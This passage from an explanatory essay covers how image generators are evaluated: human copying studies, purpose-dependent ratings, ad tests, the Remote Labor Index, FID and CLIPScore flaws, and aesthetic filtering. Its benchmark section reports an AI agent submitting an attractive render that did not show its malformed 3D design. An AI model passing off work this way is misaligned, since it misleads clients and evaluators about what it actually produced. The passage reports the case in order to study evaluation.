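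The main experiment used two DALL-E models from OpenAI, four versions of Stable Diffusion, two of Flux, and one model each from Ideogram and Luma Labs. The researchers made 554 target images from randomly chosen captions, and 277 participants each had five attempts per target. Other people then gave the results 18,550 ratings.

Raters judged how satisfied they would have been with each attempt if they had been trying to make the target image. They rated 60 per cent of the attempts as unsatisfactory. They would have been "very unsatisfied" with 27 per cent and "very satisfied" with only 10 per cent. Repeated attempts didn't help much. The fifth image was closer to the target than the first only 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The figure ranged from 51 per cent for Stable Diffusion 3 Large to 74 per cent for Luma's Photon Flash.

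Poor descriptions were only part of the problem. The researchers also asked raters whether each prompt better described the target or the picture the model had made from that prompt. Raters chose the target 54 per cent of the time for first prompts and 62 per cent for fifth prompts, so the prompts described the target at least as well as they described the model's pictures. The model could make the target and had a fair description of it, but it produced a different picture.

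Some of people's improvement came from having several tries. Their best attempt was on average 23 per cent closer to the target than their first, as measured by DreamSim, a program designed to estimate how similar two images look to people. For 100 of the targets, the researchers gave a participant's first prompt to GPT-4o, a language model, and asked for more detailed variations without showing it the target or any of the generated images. These variations achieved 52 per cent of the human improvement with the same number of tries as the participants, and 87 per cent with 20 tries.

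As in the calculation with a hundred pictures, the best of several varied results is usually better than the first, even if nobody learned anything between attempts. But blind rewriting isn't quite random, because GPT-4o was instructed to add detail, which may help in general. DreamSim also picked the best picture by comparing each one with the target, whereas a user has to recognise the best one herself.

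Users can also steer a generator by choosing among suggested images. In another experiment, with an older model, people who did this improved more than twice as much as people who reworded their prompts.

### How much of an upgrade depends on the user

People write different prompts for a better model, so a benchmark that runs the same prompts on every model can miss some of the benefit of an upgrade. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect with 1,893 participants in December 2023. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 silently rewrote each prompt. Each participant tried to copy one of 15 pictures using at least ten prompts, and the most successful fifth earned a bonus worth twice the basic pay.

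To reduce the role of luck, the researchers ran every prompt ten times and averaged the results. They measured similarity with CLIP, a neural network that turns pictures and text into lists of numbers, so that related items get similar lists. On this measure, people using DALL-E 3 without the rewriter came 0.0164 closer to the target than people using DALL-E 2, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. Their prompts were also 24 per cent longer, and the additional words had as high a proportion of nouns and adjectives as the rest.

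Jahani and colleagues ran each group's prompts on the other group's model to find out how much the longer prompts contributed. The table gives the change in similarity compared with running DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 2.

| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| Prompts written for DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

Moving the old prompts to the new model accounts for 51 per cent of the gain. The other 49 per cent appears only when people write for the new model. This matches the formula that the researchers used. If $Q(\theta, x)$ is the quality that model $\theta$ achieves with prompts $x$, and 1 and 2 stand for old and new, then

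$$Q(\theta_2,x_2)-Q(\theta_1,x_1) = \underbrace{Q(\theta_2,x_1)-Q(\theta_1,x_1)}_{\text{better model}} + \underbrace{Q(\theta_2,x_2)-Q(\theta_2,x_1)}_{\text{adapted prompts}}$$

The even split depends on changing the model first. If the prompts change first, they contribute 0.0020, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the model contributes the remaining 0.0144, or 88 per cent. The new prompts contained detail that DALL-E 2 couldn't use. So the result means that people who upgraded and kept their old prompts would have missed about half of the benefit, not that prompting accounts for half of image quality in general.

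Automatically rewriting people's prompts with GPT-4 erased 58 per cent of the gain from upgrading from DALL-E 2 (95 per cent confidence interval 40 to 76). People whose prompts were rewritten beat the DALL-E 2 group by only 0.0069. GPT-4 often added irrelevant details or slightly changed what the person had asked for. But copying an exact picture is an especially hard test for a rewriter, and someone who starts with only a vague mood might welcome the added details. Developers have since begun to train rewriters using the images that their rewritten prompts produce.

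The targets in this experiment came from stock-photo sites, so DALL-E may have been unable to reproduce some of them. Jahani and colleagues' similarity scores therefore reflect both DALL-E's limits and users' difficulty steering it, whereas the ratings Vafa and colleagues collected reflect steering and chance.

Newer generators have since replaced the models in both experiments, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of either one with the leading models of 2026. Jahani's participants also had to start afresh with every prompt, while users can now often keep a picture and ask for a single change. The 60 per cent failure rate comes from people typing prompts into a text box for older models, so it shouldn't be quoted as today's rate. The method can still be used, because the target images can be generated with whichever model is being tested.

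### What copying leaves out

A person copying a target image can see exactly what she is trying to make. The vagueness of real prompts suggests that many users don't have such a clear picture of what they want. For example, a teacher who wants her pupils to understand evaporation may have no particular diagram in mind until she sees a good one.

The copying test could be either too hard or too easy. Reproducing one exact picture is harder than getting any decent diagram, but a participant who can see the target can describe it item by item, whereas the teacher has no picture to describe.

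The test also gives no credit for a picture that is better than its target. If the target is a cluttered diagram and a participant produces a clear one, her score goes down. The similarity score may also give too little weight to the details that matter most. For example, one copy of a correct water-cycle diagram might have a new layout and different colours but get every arrow right, while another looks almost identical to the original except that its evaporation arrow points down. The second could easily score higher, though a class would learn something false from it.

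CLIP and DreamSim scores are therefore also proxy objectives. Vafa and colleagues used human ratings for their main results and found that both programs ranked the ten models in roughly the same order as people. This agreement is good evidence that the programs can measure resemblance, but it is no evidence about usefulness because the people were also rating resemblance.

Researchers can instead let participants choose their own goals. In a user study for *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), people received a scenario, chose their own design idea and tried to generate it. Those using ordinary prompts could revise them as often as they liked for 15 minutes. This is much closer to normal use, but researchers can no longer calculate how far a result is from a target, and a failure could again come from either gap.

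### One picture, several purposes

Asking people whether they like a picture is also not enough, because the answer may depend on what they would use it for. In *Understanding Subjectivity through the Lens of Motivational Context in Model-Generated Image Satisfaction* (2024), Dutta, Chen and colleagues asked annotators to rate generated pictures from 1 to 4 for three purposes: a T-shirt graphic, an illustration in a presentation, and a phone background. The pictures came from 1,338 prompts.

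A single quality score would hide differences in how well an image suits each use. For the prompt "a hedgehog", one picture averaged 3.33 as a T-shirt graphic, 3 as a presentation image and 2 as a phone background.

The researchers calculated Krippendorff's alpha across the whole collection. This measure of agreement is 1 when ratings match perfectly and about 0 when they match no better than chance. They compared individual annotators who had the same purpose in mind, then compared average ratings for different purposes.

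| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Within T-shirts | 0.447 |
| Within presentations | 0.436 |
| Within phone backgrounds | 0.347 |
| T-shirts and presentations | 0.458 |
| Presentations and phone backgrounds | 0.302 |
| T-shirts and phone backgrounds | 0.293 |

A picture that suited a T-shirt tended to suit a presentation as well, and ratings for phone backgrounds stood apart. The comparisons between purposes used averages of three people, which are steadier than one person's ratings. If purpose made no difference, those comparisons should have shown more agreement than the ones within a purpose. For phone backgrounds they showed less, which suggests that purpose did matter. (One passage in the paper gives the rankings backwards, contradicting its own tables.)

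The study is small, however, with only nine annotators in three groups of three. For any given prompt, a different group judged each purpose, so some of the apparent effect of purpose may come from differences between people. Even among people with the same purpose in mind, agreement was far from perfect, so Dutta and colleagues provide at least as much evidence that tastes differ as that purposes do. The annotators also only imagined using the images, for example on a T-shirt, and a picture that seems fine for a slide may be illegible from the back of the room.

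### Advertisements, clicks and sales

Advertising offers a test with real consequences, because a company can show different pictures to different people and record what they do. *The power of generative marketing* (Hartmann, Exner and Domdey, 2025) reports a field study with more than 173,000 ad impressions. Generated banner images competed well with professional stock photography, achieving a click-through rate up to 50 per cent higher than that of a human-made image.

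This shows that generated pictures can serve a commercial purpose outside the laboratory. The 50 per cent figure describes the most favourable comparison, however, and the winner's click rate is likely an overestimate because of regressional Goodhart.

Clicks are also an imperfect measure of what the advertiser wants. Suppose a shop shows an accurate photograph of a lamp to 1,000 people and gets 10 clicks and 4 sales, with no returns. A more flattering picture gets 15 clicks and 5 sales, but 3 buyers send the lamp back because it looks nothing like the picture. Clicks and sales have both risen, but customers keep only 2 lamps instead of 4. A developer who counted only clicks, or only sales, would choose the flattering picture. Counting returns corrects the mistake here, but some disappointed buyers don't return what they bought.

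Even when the person clicking is the one whose welfare counts, her behaviour can be a misleading guide to it. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan model people with inconsistent preferences. An impulsive side acts in the moment and may ignore the goals of a more reflective side. They then imagine a platform whose only aim is to make its users as well off as possible by their own reflective standards, but which can observe only what they do.

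Such a platform can still go wrong, because the same rise in engagement can come from content becoming more worthwhile or harder to resist. Users are glad they spent the extra time if the content became more worthwhile, but afterwards wish they hadn't if it became harder to resist.

An image company's usage records have the same problem. If an update causes people to generate 12 pictures per visit instead of 6, the pictures may have improved, leading people to find more uses for them, or each picture may now be so close to right that users keep trying again. The frequent reruns in the study of Gemini conversations are also ambiguous, since some of those users may have been frustrated and others enjoying themselves. Downloads are somewhat better evidence because a user has to choose one picture over others, but people also download pictures they never use.

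Behaviour still has some value as evidence, because a viewer gives up at least a moment to click and more to buy something. But Kleinberg and his co-authors give a reason to check it against what people say later, once the impulse has passed. A week after a user generates a picture, the company could ask whether they have used it and would choose it again.

### Paid design work

Freelance work has to meet a higher standard, since a client must be willing to accept it. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 projects that professionals had completed, most of them from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include graphic design, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent, a model that can use software and work through a task in many steps, gets the client's brief and files. Human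 evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good.

The researchers first tried scoring each project against a detailed list of requirements. They abandoned this because a project, particularly in design, could meet every requirement and still fall below a professional standard. Developers of image generators who rely on checklists made from prompts face the same problem.

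When the benchmark appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. By the middle of 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of this rise may be because the newer agents had larger budgets, a full desktop with professional software, and a second agent that criticised their work before they submitted it. In November, Claude Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.2, reached 41.3 per cent, about twice the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Anthropic figures reported in Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026).

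These scores are not success rates for image generators, because many projects involve no still pictures and others require a 3D model or a video as well. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark's leaderboard page, lists logos and advertisements among the kinds of work at which agents succeeded early on. It also reports that 45.6 per cent of failures in its analysis involved poor quality and 14.8 per cent involved inconsistency, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next. Inconsistency of this kind can make a set of pictures unusable for a client who needs several views of the same house, even if each picture is convincing on its own.

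In one failed project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic views of a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive view made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the view was supposed to show was crude and malformed. Anybody judging the picture alone would have approved it. An evaluator had to open the 3D file to discover that the picture didn't show the actual design.

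Automated evaluation struggled with such work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted its strictness until its overall pass rate matched that of human evaluators on four earlier models, about 3 per cent. It then tried the judge on two newer models:

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

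The judge ranked the models much as humans did, so its ranking could help a developer decide which version to examine further. But the judge overstated the newer models' success by a factor of two to three, so a developer could not have relied on it to estimate how often clients would be satisfied.

The human verdicts are also limited, because evaluators imagine a reasonable client rather than consulting the person who commissioned the work. The benchmark also leaves out projects that require contact with the client. A freelance designer can ask what a logo is for, show a sketch and revise it, and much of her success may depend on this. An agent that works from a complete written brief never has to find out what the client wants, so the benchmark provides little information about the steerability gap. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues more broadly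 that because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, even high scores would not show that AI could do a whole job.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, has tested models on work it needs, using its own standards. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff regularly do, including graphic design, and judged the results as they would a colleague's work. The two leading models scored 65 per cent on average. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including newer ones, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. A model can thus score about two-thirds without producing work that Epoch would accept from its staff. The averages cover many kinds of work, so they don't show how the models did on design alone.

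### A test for a small team

A reader choosing between two generators can run a test in a few days that combines the best features of these studies. The test requires about 20 people who each want a picture for a real purpose.

1. Before anyone generates anything, ask each person to write down what the picture is for and one check that it must pass. The teacher's check might be that a child who has studied the diagram can explain where the water in a puddle goes.
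2. Let each person work on her own request with both generators, for 15 minutes each. Hide the generators' names and randomise which one comes first, because people will learn something from their first session. Save every prompt and picture.
3. After each session, ask her to choose the picture she would use, or to reject them all. Rejection has to be a real option, or the test will reveal only which picture was the least bad.
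4. Run the checks on the chosen pictures with people who haven't seen the prompts. Use different children for each version of the diagram, since a child who has learned the answer from one can't test the other. A request counts as a success if the user would use the picture and it passes the check.
5. For each failure, give an experienced prompter the user's statement of purpose and at least 30 attempts with the same generator. If one of the new pictures satisfies the user and passes the check, the generator could do the job and the user lost out to the steerability gap. If none does, the producibility gap is the likelier explanation, although the expert may have missed a prompt that would have worked.
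6. Run each user's first prompt again as many times as she made attempts, and ask her to compare the best of these pictures with the one she chose, without telling her which is which. If she likes both equally, her rewording probably achieved no more than fresh rolls of the dice.

Someone who only wants to choose a generator can skip steps 5 and 6, but a developer who wants to improve one will need them. She should also collect new requests for each round of testing, because the old ones become another proxy once she has adjusted the generator to do well on them.

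With 20 requests, a small difference between two generators is weak evidence that one is better. Suppose generator A succeeds on 12 requests and generator B on 9, with both succeeding on 7 of the same requests. Then A alone succeeds on 5 and B alone on 2, and only the 7 requests on which they differ help to separate them. Seven tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 45 per cent of the time. A split of 12 to 2 in a larger test would be much more convincing, since chance alone would produce one at least that uneven only about 1 per cent of the time.

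## Training a model to match human-made images

Testing a generator with 20 people takes a few days, which is too slow to guide the hundreds of thousands of steps in pretraining. Developers therefore begin with distribution matching, which means training a model to produce pictures statistically similar to those in an existing collection. They usually do this with a squared-error loss on images blended with noise.

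### What a perfect match reproduces

A perfectly matched model draws each kind of picture as often as the collection contains it. Suppose 80 per cent of the training pictures captioned "water cycle diagram" show vapour rising only from the sea, and the other 20 per cent also show it rising from soil and puddles. A common measure of fit is log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability that a model gives to real pictures. If a generator draws the sea-only kind with probability $a$, and only the kind of diagram matters, its log-likelihood is

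$$0.8 \log a + 0.2 \log (1-a)$$

This is highest at $a = 0.8$, where it equals −0.50. A generator that drew the complete diagram 80 per cent of the time would be much better for the teacher but would score only −1.33.

How often something appears in the training images depends on what illustrators drew and how often other people copied it. Developers do adjust these frequencies; Lee and colleagues, for example, remove duplicates and thin out over-represented concepts before training. But removing duplicates doesn't remove a mistake that many illustrators made independently, because their images aren't copies of each other.

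The teacher can improve her chances by mentioning soil and puddles in the prompt, if the training captions mentioned them too. AI Engineer (2026), summarising a talk about Krea's training data, warns that captioning software may repeatedly leave out an important visual property, so the model learns it as an unexplained default. If captions never describe where the arrows start, the teacher's extra words may have little effect. Lee and colleagues argue that even an undesirable image is useful if its caption is accurate, because it teaches the model what to avoid later.

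She can also ask for more pictures. If each has a 20 per cent chance of being a complete diagram, five attempts give her a 67 per cent chance of getting at least one, though she has to recognise which one is complete.

### Right style, wrong content

The sea-only diagram is a faithful copy of a common mistake. A generator can also make mistakes that are rare in its training pictures, because some of them hardly affect the loss. An arrowhead 20 pixels square takes up 400 of the 1,048,576 pixels in a picture that measures 1,024 pixels on each side, or about 0.04 per cent. The squared-error loss gives no extra weight to an error that changes the meaning. Getting the arrowhead wrong costs about as much as an equally large error in a patch of sky. (Most models work on a compressed code instead of pixels, so the percentage is only a rough guide.)

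In a water-cycle diagram, background colours, shading and lettering cover much more of the page than the arrows do and recur in thousands of school posters, so the network gets far more training on them. It may produce a diagram with a poster's soft blues and tidy labels but with the evaporation arrow pointing down into the sea.

Better training should make the reversed arrow rarer, since illustrators seldom draw one. But it won't add the missing arrows over soil and puddles.

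### A good fit and 99 per cent noise

Even a very good log-likelihood doesn't guarantee that a model's pictures are any good, as Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, show with a simple construction. Let $p(x)$ be the probability density that an excellent model gives to picture $x$, and let $q(x)$ be the density from a model that produces only random noise. A third model uses the excellent one 1 per cent of the time and the noise model 99 per cent of the time:

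$$m(x) = 0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,q(x)$$

Someone who asks this model for 100 pictures will get about 99 pictures of noise. But $q(x)$ can't be negative, so for every real picture used to test the model,

$$\log m(x) \ge \log\,[0.01\,p(x)] = \log p(x) - \log 100$$

The mixture therefore loses at most $\log 100 \approx 4.61$ nats, the unit for natural logarithms, compared with the excellent model.

This loss is small because the log-likelihood of a picture grows with the number of values in it, while $\log 100$ stays the same. Theis and colleagues point out that two models can differ by thousands of nats even for pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. Such a picture contains 3,072 colour values, so the loss is at most 0.0015 nats per value. For a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, it is about 0.0000015.

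Log-likelihood also measures how compactly a model could store a picture. The 4.61 nats equal 6.6 bits, so switching to the model that draws mostly noise would add less than one byte to each stored picture.

Conversely, a program that stores its training pictures and returns them with imperceptible noise will produce convincing images but have a very poor log-likelihood on pictures it hasn't stored. Theis and colleagues conclude that log-likelihood and visual quality are largely independent.

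The noisy mixture would still be useful for some purposes. Suppose a user has a photograph with a missing corner and wants the model to fill it in. The visible part is far more probable under the excellent model than under the noise model, so by Bayes' rule the excellent model gets a weight of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 99\,q(x)/p(x)}$$

where $x$ is now the visible part. If that part is a billion times likelier under the excellent model, the weight is 0.9999999. The same mixture can repair old photographs well and fail nearly everyone who wants a new picture. For this reason, Theis and colleagues recommend evaluating a model directly on the application it is meant for.

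The choice of measure also matters when a model is too simple to match its collection. Theis and colleagues fitted a single bell curve to data with several clusters. Maximising log-likelihood stretched the curve across all the clusters and the empty space between them. An image generator with this fault might draw odd hybrids of a map and a landscape. Two other measures produced a curve that fitted one cluster well but missed the rest, which in an image generator might mean it never draws a map.

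The example shows only that a fault obvious to every user can have almost no effect on an average. No developer would release a generator that drew noise 99 times in 100, and the usual squared-error loss is not the same as log-likelihood.

### Fréchet Inception Distance

Researchers can also compare a model's pictures with real ones directly. The most common way is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), introduced in 2017. A program runs tens of thousands of pictures from each set through Inception-v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, and records 2,048 numbers, or features, for each picture. It then compares the averages and the spread of the two sets:

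$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

- $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the average features of the real and generated pictures.
- $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ are their covariance matrices, which record how much each feature varies and how features vary together.
- $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal.

A lower FID is better, and 0 means the two sets have the same feature averages and covariances. With a single feature, FID is the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Suppose the real pictures have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. A generator with an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 2 gets an FID of 1. So does a generator with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, although the first has a consistent bias and the second lacks variety.

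*A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) describes FID as a convenient approximation to a more general distance between distributions, one that treats the features as following a bell curve. According to *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026), earlier studies found that the features of standard picture collections don't follow a bell curve, and that resizing the same pictures differently can shift FID by several points.

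FID also doesn't measure whether users get the pictures they asked for. If a generator's outputs were shuffled among its users, so that the teacher received a hedgehog and someone else received her water cycle, the FID would not change.

### When people and FID disagree

In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) compared FID with human judgement. They gave four generators of the time 1,000 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Annotators rated how much each generated image looked like a real photograph, on a scale from 1 to 5, and rated the original photographs the same way. They also rated how well each picture matched its caption, which brought the total to 15,000 annotations.

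| Source of the pictures | Realism (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 4.49 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 3.09 | 32.19 |
| GLIDE | 2.56 | 39.80 |
| CogView2 | 2.19 | 29.57 |
| LAFITE | 1.77 | 34.46 |

CogView2 had the best FID, but people ranked it third of the four generators. The FID ranking matched people's judgement of which generator was more realistic in only three of the six possible pairs, no better than chance. Otani and colleagues noticed irregular textures in CogView2's pictures that its FID did not reflect. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) offers a likely reason: a network trained to recognise objects learns to ignore variations in texture and sharpness, because a blurred photograph of a dog should still be labelled as a dog.

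Four generators are too few to establish how often FID is wrong, and all four are now obsolete. The human ratings also measure realism, which is only sometimes what a user wants. Their reliability also depended on the question asked. In a pilot study, agreement between annotators about realism rose from 0.18 to 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha when the researchers replaced a general question about quality with one about whether the picture looked real or AI-generated.

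FID is still the standard measure in much academic work. Otani and colleagues surveyed 37 papers on text-to-image generation and found that 17 relied entirely on automatic measures. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) defends such measures as a reproducible baseline when large human studies are impractical, but acknowledges that FID underrates diffusion models' pictures of faces. Lee and Pak write in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) that FID has become a target that shapes how researchers develop and tune models.

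FID can also no longer distinguish the best generators' images from real photographs. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports an FID of 1.68 for 50,000 real photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, that weren't in the training set. Several recent generators score better than that, below 1.5, and one that Yang and colleagues trained directly on FID reached 0.72. But when they showed people grids of pictures, even the strongest generator they tested lost to the real photographs. A fresh sample of real photographs has slightly different averages from the training set, and a generator can match the training set's averages more closely than that sample does without making any single picture look more real.

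Training on FID made the pictures look better than the base model's, so FID has some value as an objective. But the generator with the lowest FID didn't make the best-looking pictures. In a stress test, Yang and colleagues trained one generator on Inception-based scores with a learning rate 100 times their usual one. Its FID improved from 3.31 to 2.09, but its pictures developed visible artefacts and unnatural colours. A measure based on six networks worsened from 13.7 to 50.7.

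FID also depends on which real pictures are used for comparison. Lee and Pak generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5, increasing the number of denoising steps from 15 to 50, and compared them with six collections of real pictures. More steps generally improved scores from ImageReward, a preference reward model. FID also improved when measured against two collections of faces, but it got worse against three collections of varied photographs.

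To find out why, they measured precision (how closely the generated pictures resemble real ones) and recall (how much of the real pictures' variety the generated ones cover). On celebrity portraits, precision accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in FID and recall for almost none. On Flickr30K, a varied collection, recall accounted for 85 per cent and precision for 31 per cent. (The two overlap, so the figures can exceed 100 in total.) A developer could make every picture better and still see FID get worse because the pictures had become less varied. The experiment used only one old generator, and ImageReward is itself a proxy objective, but the contrast between the collections is large.

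A sudden jump in FID is a useful sign to developers that something in training has broken, but a small improvement is very weak evidence that users are better off.

### Choosing which pictures to match

Developers rarely try to match everything they collect. Many select training pictures with an aesthetic score, which changes the distribution that the model will learn. If a kind of picture makes up a share $p_k$ of the collection and a fraction $a_k$ of it passes the filter, its new share is

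$$p'_k = \frac{p_k\,a_k}{\sum_j p_j\,a_j}$$

Suppose 10 per cent of water-cycle pictures are glowing landscapes and 90 per cent are plain labelled diagrams. If 60 per cent of the landscapes pass an aesthetic filter but only 5 per cent of the diagrams do, landscapes will make up 57 per cent of what remains. A generator that matched the filtered collection perfectly would draw a landscape more often than a diagram. The aesthetic score would shape what the generator draws even without a reward model. AI Engineer's summary similarly notes that favouring conventionally attractive images changes the model's distribution even if each filtering decision looks reasonable.

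Many developers have used the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a program that estimates how attractive people will find a picture. Krea found it strongly biased towards images of women, blurred backgrounds, soft textures and bright lighting. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) examined about 1.2 billion images that the predictor had selected from a larger collection. The predictor was more likely to keep images whose captions mentioned women, and more likely to remove those whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people.

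These biases resemble the glossy style that many people recognise as AI-generated. Krea and Black Forest Labs (BFL), which makes the Flux models, trained a model to avoid this style. BFL's *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* describes the usual "AI look" as oversaturated and reports that the new model beat earlier open models in human preference tests. Selection by aesthetic score probably contributes to the look, but preference training could also produce it, and the comparison doesn't separate the two causes.

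Yang and colleagues provide more direct evidence that a model takes on the look of the pictures it is trained to match. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to match 60,000 stylised pictures made with GPT-4o, and its output became stylised in the same way. Lee and colleagues exclude AI-generated pictures from pretraining. They found that even a small proportion biased the model's output, because such pictures tend to be easier to learn.

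Because Krea relies less on aesthetic scores in pretraining, its model can make more unusual pictures, but it also makes more ordinary and unattractive ones. A user who wants a polished picture from a five-word prompt may prefer a more heavily filtered model, unless she needs something the filter removed.

### Typical faces and extreme faces

The best argument for distribution matching is that once a generator matches its collection, it can't improve its fit by drawing something stranger. A generator trained on a beauty score, by contrast, can keep raising its score with more extreme pictures. Matching also teaches a generator things that are hard to capture in a score, such as how shadows fall or how a hand grips a cup. And it preserves rare kinds of picture, so a user with an unusual purpose has some chance of getting what she needs.

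Some researchers had warned that human values are fragile, so that an advanced AI which learned all but one of them might produce a terrible outcome. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks wrong, but systems trained to imitate faces don't leave out the nose.

One critic replied that the real test was the most face-like image possible, which wouldn't look human. In the online argument that followed, defenders of the analogy objected that image generators don't search for such an image. A diffusion model samples from the range of faces it has learned, and training it harder makes the faces more realistic, not more extreme. One commenter showed that StyleGAN2, an older kind of face generator, draws an ordinary face even from its single most probable input. The grotesque images the critic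 had in mind come from a different method, which searches for the picture that a face-recognising program scores highest.

The critics answered that nobody who wants an excellent essay is satisfied with a typical one. To get something better than typical, a developer has to push towards a measure of quality, and the old problem returns. They pointed out that guidance, which strengthens a prompt's effect on the picture, already applies some of this pressure. According to *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026), guidance with weight $w$ aims for the distribution

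$$p(x \mid c)^w\,p(x)^{1-w} \;\propto\; p(x)\,p(c \mid x)^w$$

Here $p(x)$ is how common picture $x$ is in the model's output without a prompt, and $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability that caption $c$ fits it. If the caption is "a face", the second factor measures how face-like the picture is, and a higher $w$ gives that factor more influence.

At ordinary weights, this rarely produces distorted images. Suppose a normal portrait has a 0.9 probability of fitting the caption, while a distorted image fits with certainty but is a million times rarer. With $w = 7.5$, the setting Lee and Pak used, the distorted image would appear only about twice for every million portraits. A probability can't exceed 1, so the distorted image can't fit the caption much better than a portrait that already fits well.

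Guidance does much more harm to variety. Suppose that without extra guidance, half of a model's faces are clear frontal portraits that fit the caption with probability 0.9, and half are shadowy profiles that fit with probability 0.3. At $w = 4$, the portraits become $3^3 = 27$ times as common as the profiles and make up 96 per cent of the faces. These figures are only a rough guide, because real guidance does not sample exactly from its target distribution. But *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) also says that guidance suppresses less common kinds of picture. In a simplified mathematical model, *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) finds that guidance pulls pictures too tightly towards the centre of each group. The pictures look sharper and fit the prompt better, but they differ less from one another. In this respect, guided faces become too typical,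 which is nearly the opposite of what the critics feared.

The critics have a stronger case on reward training. A reward model's score need not have an upper limit, and training can move the generator far from the pictures it first learned to match. Lee and colleagues found that rewarding only aesthetics and prompt-following could produce pictures that looked plausible at first glance but had extra fingers or malformed limbs. Yang and colleagues' stress test shows that even a measure of distribution matching can do this when a developer optimises it aggressively. The defenders' argument therefore holds for a base model that samples what it has learned, and largely for one with moderate guidance, but it doesn't cover a generator trained heavily against a score.

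The critics are also right that a typical picture may not be good enough. The clearest water-cycle diagram for ten-year-olds may be very rare in the training collection, or nobody may have drawn it yet, and training a generator to match the collection does not make it favour that diagram. One defender suggested that the failure worth worrying about was a realistic picture of the wrong thing, such as a corpse when the user asked for a happy person. To catch this, a developer needs a way to check the picture against the request.

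## Scoring images by agreement with the prompt

Most users give an image generator only a prompt, so developers can usually check the image only against that prompt. Prompt agreement is how well an image matches its prompt, as judged by people or by a model. Researchers first gave each image a single score for agreement and later began to check each of the prompt's requirements separately.

### CLIPScore

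The simplest automatic score uses CLIP, the network that turns pictures and text into lists of numbers. According to *Are metrics measuring what they should?* (2022), CLIP has one part for pictures and another for descriptions. Its developers trained both on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, so that a picture's list would be close to the list for its own description and far from the lists for others.

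Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues turned this closeness into a score in *CLIPScore* (2021):

$$\text{CLIPScore}(c, v) = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(c, v),\ 0)$$

Here $c$ is the list for the text and $v$ is the list for the picture. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Real lists contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If the prompt's list is (3, 4) and the picture's is (12, −5), multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives 36 − 20 = 16. The lists have lengths 5 and 13, so the cosine is 16/65, or about 0.25, and the score is 0.62. A picture with the list (24, −7) has a cosine of 0.35 and scores 0.88.

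The factor of 2.5 only makes the scores easier to read, by spreading typical cosines over most of the range from 0 to 1. Hessel and colleagues never saw a negative cosine in their data, but they set a floor of zero to be safe.

Researchers designed the score to judge captions written for existing pictures, and later used it to judge pictures made from prompts. It has serious weaknesses in this second role because CLIP is poor at counting objects and at working out how the parts of a scene fit together, as Hu, Liu and colleagues point out in *TIFA* (2023). This is probably a result of how CLIP is trained. To pick the right description of a water-cycle diagram from a batch of unrelated ones, it only has to notice the sea, the cloud and the arrows. It rarely has to choose between "an arrow from the sea to the cloud" and "an arrow from the cloud to the sea", so reversing the arrow may hardly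 change the score.

### Asking questions about the picture

TIFA, the method that Hu and colleagues proposed, splits the prompt into small parts and checks each one. For the prompt "a photo of three dogs", it works like this:

1. A language model (GPT-3 in the original version) picks out the elements "photo", "three" and "dogs".
2. It writes two questions about each element. For "three", these are "Are there three dogs?" and "How many dogs are there?", with a choice of answers.
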